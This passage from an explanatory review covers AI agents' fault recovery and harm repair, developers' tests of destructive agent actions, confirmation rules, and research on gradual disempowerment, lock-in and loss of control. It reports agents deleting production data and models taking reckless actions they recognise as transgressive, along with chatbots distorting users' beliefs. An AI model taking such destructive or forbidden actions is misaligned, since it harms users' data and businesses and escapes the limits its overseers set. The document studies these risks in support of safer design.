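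Newer commercial models did no better. The table shows recovery rates for three ways of handling a fault. In the first, the agent just tries again. In the second, it attaches a unique label to each request so that the server carries out a repeated request only once. In the third, it keeps a local record of what it has tried but cannot check what happened on the server.

| Models | Success without a fault | Simple retry | Labelled requests | Local record |
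|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B | 83.5% | 42.8% | 53.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 21.1% | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 21.9% | 33.1% | 21.7% |

With only 12 tasks, the commercial models' lower rates don't prove that they are worse at recovering. For Gemini with simple retry, the plausible range runs from about 3 to 44 percent. Sah and colleagues also didn't test the strongest models available in late 2026.

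The tools made more difference than the choice of model. Labelled requests help only if the server checks the labels, and servers did this in only three of the 12 tasks. When Sah and colleagues added label checking to every server, the commercial models' recovery rate rose from 33 to 97 percent, with no duplicate effects. Most remaining failures happened because the model returned an empty or invalid response.

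The timing of the fault mattered as well. On four tasks that allowed a comparison, the commercial models recovered as follows.

| When the fault occurred | Simple retry | Labelled requests | Checking before retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anything had changed | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change but before the confirmation | 43% | 46% | 75% |

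If nothing has changed, trying again is safe. If the change is complete, the agent only needs to find that out. A half-finished change is harder because the agent has to repair it. In one task, an interrupted Git command left behind a lock file that stopped every later attempt. The agent could check the state of the project, but it also needed a permitted way to remove the file.

### What people want from a repair

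When full restoration is impossible or too slow, someone has to decide what a good repair would be. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 230 people to compare pairs of repair plans for problems that an agent had caused. Across 1,130 comparisons, people tended to prefer fast plans aimed closely at the problem, even if these were less thorough or did less to prevent a repeat. Priorities varied with the setting. For example, good communication and respect for the user's choices mattered more in scenarios about mental-health support, and speed mattered more when an agent was directing city traffic.

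People often disagreed about which plan in a pair to choose. On the 130 pairs that two people rated, their agreement was 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If both plans were equally popular overall, the two people would have chosen the same one about 58 percent of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in values, so a repair that suits most people may still be wrong for a particular user.

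The BackBench benchmark starts agents in 50 situations on a Linux desktop where the harm has already happened. In one, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information to a company-wide chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. To repair this well, the agent should delete the message, check who still has access, post the file in the right place and tell the people affected. This limits further exposure, but anyone who already opened the file still knows what was in it.

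Li and colleagues trained a small model on the human comparisons and used it to choose among ten repair plans written by an AI model. About 67 percent of the time, people preferred the resulting repairs to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 working without this help. The figure was 61 percent when another model was given a written list of what people value rather than trained on their choices. These figures compare repairs with each other and don't measure how often any agent fixed the harm. The agent in the benchmark is also told that something has gone wrong, whereas neither company in the database cases could rely on its agent to notice.

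### Developers' own tests

AI companies have begun to test their models for destructive actions before release. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates for one such test, on destructive actions in live systems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0 percent of the time, Opus 4.6 (the model that deleted PocketOS's database) failed 8.2 percent, and Mythos Preview failed 0.8 percent.

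Destructive actions are much more common when the situation has already started to go wrong. In another Anthropic test, described in *Claude Code*, researchers selected records of coding sessions that contained destructive actions and had models continue from partway through. Opus 4.6 acted destructively in at least 40 percent of these continuations, and Mythos Preview in up to a quarter. Neither test measures how likely a destructive action is in ordinary work, because the researchers chose situations likely to lead to one.

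The trend isn't steady. In its report on the later Mythos 5, Anthropic rates the model's overall behaviour as slightly worse than Mythos Preview's and says it still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to pursue a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that it recognises these actions as transgressive as it takes them. Better labels would do little to prevent such actions, since the model already has the information a label would supply.

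OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions or deleting data. The comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's fuller report. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many warnings of more serious misaligned behaviour, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Those warnings cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't show how far destructive actions in particular have fallen.

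### What written rules can do

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to take special care with potentially destructive actions and says that stopping for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. Because waiting for people can waste a lot of time on a long task, it also suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working while making its choices clear and reversible. OpenAI's Model Spec asks the assistant to avoid side effects that its user wouldn't approve of, such as wiping a desktop it was asked to tidy.

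The PocketOS case shows how such rules can fail. The agent's instructions told it never to run destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user asked. The agent deleted a storage volume, which isn't a Git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover the deletion even though its purpose did. A more general rule against irreversible actions would have covered the deletion only if the agent had recognised it as irreversible, and the agent had guessed that it would affect only the test copy.

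Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits. He wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and to issue access tokens that work only for the task at hand. His token was meant for managing web addresses but could delete anything in the account. Railway says that narrower tokens were available but that its design didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to web addresses would have stopped the deletion, whatever the agent believed.

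### When to stop and ask

Requiring confirmation also interrupts work. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how much by replaying 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks and counting how often different rules would have stopped the agent for approval. They also looked at 29 runs in which an attacker had tricked the agent with hidden instructions and the researchers could identify the harmful action.

| Rule for asking | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Successful ordinary runs with no request (out of 770) | Harmful actions held for approval (out of 29) |
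|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 1,087 | 312 | 9 |
| Changes, but not reading | 1,895 | 118 | 18 |
| Reversibility Classes, with extra checks after the agent has read data | 1,904 | 119 | 29 |

The classes caught more attacks than the simple rule about changes, but they didn't reduce the number of requests. All 11 extra catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. Saving copies in advance made only one request in the ordinary runs unnecessary, because few of the recorded actions were private file changes that a saved copy can fully reverse.

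About one in five of the agent's actions in the ordinary runs would have needed approval under the classes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a mistake does and how often people catch one when asked. Suppose each request takes a minute to check and one in 200 concerns a mistake. Checking then costs 200 minutes for every mistake, so

asking is worthwhile if chance of catching the mistake × minutes of damage prevented > 200.

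If a mistake would take five hours to repair, asking is worthwhile only if people catch at least two-thirds of such mistakes. If an undo button reduces the repair to ten minutes, asking isn't worthwhile even if people catch every one. If a mistake would permanently destroy 500 hours of work, asking is worthwhile even if people catch only one in 100.

However, people who see many harmless approval requests may stop reading them, so each unnecessary request may reduce the chance of catching a mistake. Waghmare and Sufi counted the requests but didn't test how people would respond to them. Developers can also make a model refuse too much, but greater caution about destructive actions doesn't have to make it less helpful. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took fewer destructive actions than its predecessor and also refused fewer reasonable requests.

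The calculation gives designers a reason to make actions reversible first and request approval only for the rest. Railway does this for volumes by delaying their deletion for 48 hours, which lets the agent continue without interruption and gives the customer time to object, provided that someone notices. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes because PocketOS's whole business had stopped. If an agent deleted a record that nobody opened until the end of the quarter, the deletion would go unnoticed until after the delay had expired.

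## Can a gradual narrowing of society's choices be detected in time?

When an agent deletes a database, someone eventually notices. A society could also lose choices through many small changes, each of which people approved and could have reversed at the time. Checking actions one by one may never reveal this kind of loss.

### Twenty reversible steps

Suppose a firm's staff do 20 tasks, and each year the firm hands one of them to an AI system. Staff who stop doing a task can take it back for three years, after which they lose the skill. Every year the managers check whether they could reverse that year's handover, and they always find that they could. But after year 20, staff can take back only the last three tasks.

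| Year | Tasks the AI does | Can the firm reverse this year's handover? | Tasks staff could do without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | Yes | 19 |
| 10 | 10 | Yes | 13 |
| 20 | 20 | Yes | 3 |

The yearly check misses the loss because a skill disappears only after three years without practice, and nobody has to approve the lack of practice. Managers who looked four years ahead would see that each handover will lead to the loss of a skill unless someone steps in. If they ask only what this year's handover changes, their baseline already includes all the earlier losses. Using the firm's first year as the baseline would show 17 lost skills, although it would also count any that staff would have lost anyway, for example through retirement.

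The firm might recover a lost skill by hiring from a competitor, but only if the competitor's staff still have it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as a build-up of local, often rational decisions to delegate, and notes that human societies have been resilient because their many parts tended to fail in different ways. If every firm hands over the same tasks in the same order, no competitor will still have staff with the lost skill.

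### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence through the ordinary decisions of firms, governments and consumers, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. They note that pay for work has made up about 60 percent of the US economy for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, governments and firms would have less reason to keep people educated, prosperous or content, even if everyone could still vote. A state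 that lives on oil revenue, and so can listen less to its citizens, is the nearest existing example.

Competition makes this hard to stop, because a firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. In the example above, skills could even start to disappear before the AI is ready, because people have less reason to learn a task they expect a machine to take over.

A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If a government supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues add that people could become richer while this happens, so rising incomes would not rule out the problem.

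Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of gradual narrowing because in them every feedback makes the problem worse and almost nobody fights back. How people respond to a technology depends on what they believe about it, just as a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Merely expecting powerful AI could therefore provoke political movements and serious conflict, and the trend could split, reverse or jump.

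Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that firms profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence politics and opinion, and that AI surveillance could make protest less effective. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, since resistance works best while institutions still need the people resisting. Neither paper measures how long institutions will need them. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but a society in conflict over AI could also end up with fewer choices.

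Delegating decisions to AI does not by itself show that people have been permanently disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep real decision rights, alternatives to the AI systems they use, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. To show permanent disempowerment, a researcher would need evidence that people had handed over important authority, that this had weakened their influence, and that they had no realistic way to regain it. Most available data cover only the handover of authority.

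### Lock-in and the point of no return

Lock-in occurs when some condition of society becomes very hard to change and stays that way for a long time. Rulers have often tried to make their regimes permanent, but they die, and their successors want different things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. An institution run by AI systems could store an exact record of its goals, regularly check its systems against that record, and repair any that had drifted. If no outside rival could overthrow it, it might pursue the same goals for millions of years.

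In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely possible futures differ in value, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists several, including institutions that AI enforces, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first people who do not age and die. MacAskill says he isn't confident that these will happen, and the figure of a third is his own judgement, not a measurement.

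Lock-in could also happen in stages. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the way a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one. Suppose a regime has a 50 percent chance of losing power in its first decade. If the risk stays the same each decade, the regime has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting a century. If it uses each decade to halve the risk for the next, it has a 29 percent chance of lasting a century and almost the same chance of lasting forever. An observer in the first decade would see the same 50 percent risk in both cases.

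Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, admits in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy" and rests on no detailed technical report. He links to informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote the fuller 2022 argument. That argument focuses more on what would be technically possible than on how likely anyone is to do it.

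People could run out of time long before anything looks locked in. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. He gives three examples:

- A developer still has a dangerous AI system contained, but others are about to build their own and there is no time to persuade them to stop.
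- Weaker AI systems have become so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down.
- AI tools for persuasion have made public debate so partisan that governments can't take the risk seriously.

An AI system holds political power in none of these, so someone watching for a takeover would see nothing wrong. Kokotajlo also allows that influence may disappear over several years rather than in one day.

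The point of no return depends on who is trying to reverse the change and what resources they have. A firm that relies on its own staff reaches it three years after each handover, while a firm that can hire from competitors reaches it later. An industry reaches it when the last person who could teach the skill retires.

### Are people's ideas becoming less varied?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) searched people's beliefs for an early sign of lock-in. Language models learn from what people write, and people adopt some of what the models tell them. Developers then train new models on what those people write. A person can therefore hear their own opinion from a model and mistake it for independent confirmation.

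In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's reported belief a weight of λ<sub>1</sub>, and each person gives the AI's answer a weight of λ<sub>2</sub>, where 1 means trusting it as much as their own. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub> > 1.

The left side is the total weight that one person's opinion has across the group after it passes through the AI once. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, it is exactly 1. If trust is slightly higher, the opinion gains weight with every pass, and early mistakes outweigh new evidence. When Qiu and colleagues simulated this, the group moved towards the truth in all 15 runs with a value of 0.9, but settled on a false belief in every run with a value of 1.1.

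This assumes that nobody allows for the repetition. Qiu and colleagues mention opposing forces, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from people's opinions. They also used a language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four controversial topics. Opinions on all four ended up bunched near one extreme, but real people may change their minds less easily than simulated ones.

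The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a set of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and grouped them into a tree, with specific ideas at the ends of the branches and broad themes near the trunk. They then calculated

diversity = 1 − log(average of T / C) / log T,

where T is the number of concepts in the tree and C is the size of the smallest group containing both of two concepts picked at random from people's messages. The score is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if every pair belonged to a group of 1,000.

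| Test | GPT-4 conversations | GPT-3.5 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity over the year, all ideas | Fell | Fell |
| Diversity over the year, ideas about morality, politics or religion | Fell | Rose |
| Trend in those same ideas when a new model version arrived | Turned downward at the one change tested | Turned downward at both changes |

The rise in diversity in the GPT-3.5 conversations is evidence against a simple narrowing. The downward turns after updates are harder to attribute to other causes, because most other influences change gradually and would not alter the trend on the day of an update. But a new version might also attract different uses. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures of diversity pointed downward after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and recommend randomised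 trials, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

The study found a correlation between model updates and less varied messages, but it didn't measure whether people had fewer ideas available to them. If everyone in a town with ten restaurants starts eating at the same one, their meals become less varied, but they lose choices only if other restaurants close.

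### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm to individual users by having AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They defined a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the models mostly rated the potential for such harm. On a four-level scale, more than 95 percent of the models' ratings fell within one level of a human's.

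| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | About 0.3% |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Some people sent messages the AI had written for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

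Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend by classifying over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. But the people giving ratings may have changed. Suppose that, of every 100 rated conversations, five are disempowering and 50 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model leads to 40 fewer complaints, the disempowering share rises from 5 percent to more than 8 percent, even though the number of disempowering conversations stays the same.

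The study found harm in a small share of conversations and a rising trend whose cause is unknown. It didn't show that people's later choices had narrowed, because the researchers examined each conversation separately and could not follow anyone over time. Their definition also covers what happens to a person in one situation, not what they can still do.

A company that relied on user satisfaction to detect disempowerment would miss much of it. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment, and also to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower than average only where people had gone against their own values or judgement, often with signs of regret.

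### Dependence and lost skills

Dependence is closer to a loss of options, because somebody who can't manage without a system has lost the option of giving it up. Sharma and colleagues analysed 3,850 conversations with signs of moderate or severe reliance. Some users consulted the AI compulsively, dismissed help from other people or became distressed about message limits. In about a quarter of these conversations, the user's other sources of support appeared to have collapsed. But the AI may not have caused this collapse, since people with nobody else to turn to have more reason to rely on a chatbot. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to follow people from before they started using it.

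Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing influence, so a count of lost skills would give harmless losses the same weight as harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters or to act on their values. Similarly, a firm may no longer need staff who can file paper records, but it does need someone who can check the accounts its AI produces.

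Forecasts of when skill loss becomes permanent depend heavily on the assumed rate of loss. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) simulates the "time to irreversibility" for institutions that use AI. It assumes that they lose 8 percent of their capacity a year, which would halve it in about eight years. Yet one of the studies it cites in support reportedly found that people relying on AI lost 10 to 15 percent of a skill every month. At 10 percent a month, half would be gone in under seven months. The paper tests annual rates from 3 percent, which would halve capacity in about 23 years, to 15 percent, which would halve it in about four. These simulations show what would follow from a given rate, but they are not evidence that any institution is losing capacity at that rate.

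### Why trends are hard to interpret

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. These figures would indicate how much people delegate to AI, but not whether they could stop. In the firm's third year, the AI does 15 percent of the tasks and staff have lost none of their skills. If staff had regularly practised every task, the AI could do all 20 tasks and staff would still have lost no skills.

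Researchers also can't compare society with a version of itself that never adopted AI. They could compare firms or countries that adopted it at different times, but these affect one another. If a firm that uses AI lets its experts go and they join a firm that doesn't, the gap between the two firms exaggerates the loss of skill. If colleges stop teaching the skill because demand has fallen, both firms suffer and comparing them won't show the loss. A randomised trial has the same limitation, because it can measure what a chatbot does to its users but not what happens when everyone's employer, school and government use one.

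People may recognise a threshold only after they have crossed it. Kulveit and colleagues list where such thresholds lie as an open research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect a subtle loss of control until they have given up their authority. It suggests methods like time-series forecasting or studies that follow the same subjects for years, but says that researchers must first clearly define what they are trying to detect. In the firm, the most relevant figure, the number of tasks staff could do, stays at 20 for the first three years even as the first loss approaches.

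Finally, people adjust what they want to what they have. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, distinguishes opting for a future, which means confronting a major choice and making it one's own, from drifting into it through habit or circumstance. A system that ranks careers or recommends a course of study can offer plenty of choices while weakening a person's ability to question the goals behind them. Someone who has drifted may be satisfied, so a survey asking people whether they have enough choice could give the same result before and after a serious loss. Measures of human power that count many possible goals don't rely on people's current wishes, but someone still has to choose which goals to count.

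### Statistical warnings of a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists have studied systems with tipping points, thresholds beyond which a system shifts into a different state and tends to stay there. Some of these systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach the threshold. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) describes how researchers can look for this slowing in the data.

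In the simplest model, a fraction a of each disturbance is still present at the next measurement. The correlation between one measurement and the next is then a, and

variance = s<sup>2</sup> / (1 − a<sup>2</sup>),

where s<sup>2</sup> is the variance of the new shocks that arrive between measurements. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance becomes about four times as large. Researchers therefore treat a rise in both correlation and variance as a possible warning.

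The model of shared beliefs behaves in this way. If the product in its formula is 0.25, an opinion loses three-quarters of its weight on each trip through the AI, but if the product is 0.9, it loses only a tenth. In principle, researchers could track how long factual mistakes keep circulating after someone corrects them. If that time kept increasing, the loop might be approaching its threshold.

False alarms are common for several reasons. If the shocks double in size, the variance quadruples even though the system recovers as quickly as before. Shocks that last longer, such as a scandal that stays in the news for months, increase the correlation. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) point out in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* that some systems tip by pure chance, and that the records of those that did can show the supposed warning signs even though no threshold was getting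 closer. A method that seems to have predicted famous collapses may therefore do much worse on cases that weren't chosen in hindsight.

If few social trends are approaching a threshold, most alarms from even a fairly accurate test will be false, as with warnings about rare irreversible actions. Social data are also scarce. With 20 yearly figures, an estimated correlation of 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.4, so researchers could hardly tell a stable system from one in trouble.

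The method can also miss real losses. A large enough shock can push a system over its threshold with no slowing beforehand. Some losses also involve no tipping point, as in the firm, where skills expire one after another.

A warning can also look like a false alarm because people changed course in response, which prevented the predicted loss. This follows from Jedlička's point that people respond to what they expect. A record of failed predictions therefore doesn't prove that a warning system is useless.

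### Practising without the AI

A more direct way to find out whether people can take a task back is to have them do it. None of the studies above ran such a drill, but the firm's managers could run one as follows:

1. They choose some of the tasks that the AI does and switch it off for those tasks for a week, without telling staff in advance which ones.
2. Staff do the work with only the people, records and tools that the firm would have if it lost the AI for good.
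3. Someone outside the team records the quality of the work, its cost and how long staff take to reach an acceptable standard.
4. The managers compare the results with limits that they set beforehand.

In year 4, staff can no longer do one of the four tasks that the AI does, so testing one task at random has a 25 percent chance of revealing the loss. Testing the task that staff gave up longest ago is certain to reveal it, but too late to prevent it. The drill therefore has to measure how quickly staff get back up to standard, as well as whether they succeed. If they need a day after one year away from a task, a week after two years and a month after nearly three, managers can see the loss coming in time to prevent it.

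Staff may also be able to take back any one task but not several at once. Suppose the firm has six people to spare and each task needs three. Each of the last three tasks would pass a separate drill, but the firm could take back only two at once. A drill covering the whole office would reveal this and also show whether staff had been relying on an AI system in another department.

Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions suggest that, besides testing ability, the managers need to check who has the authority to switch the system off, whether the firm can get its records out and whether another supplier could take over. A firm whose staff have lost a skill may still be able to change suppliers, but it would remain dependent on AI.

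Drills also refresh the skills they test, so the tasks staff have practised are no longer a fair sample of the rest. To keep all 20 skills, staff would have to practise each task at least once every three years, or about seven tasks a year. The managers might decide that some skills aren't worth this and let them go, which would at least be a deliberate choice. But competition could push them to let too many go, since a rival that skips the drills has lower costs. A regulator could require every firm to run drills, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more such a measure costs, the more firms will try to get round it, and that it works much less well if other countries don't adopt it.

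Larger institutions could start by doing a sample of their work without AI. A tax authority might have officials assess a few hundred returns this way and compare their speed and accuracy with earlier years. Success would show only that the authority could manage without AI while banks, employers and courts kept their own systems running. A drill across all institutions at once would better test society's options, but it could do real harm, especially in hospitals, so planners would have to rely partly on simulations. No drill would show whether people still wanted to take the work back, or whether they would choose well if they did.

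A failed drill helps only if the managers have agreed in advance how to respond, and the limit they set has to allow for losses already under way. Suppose they want staff to always be able to do at least 15 of the 20 tasks without AI. If they stop handing over tasks only when the number falls to 15, in year 8, staff will still lose the skills for the three tasks handed over most recently unless they start practising them, leaving only 12. To keep 15 without any practice, the managers would have to stop in year 5, when staff can still do 18.
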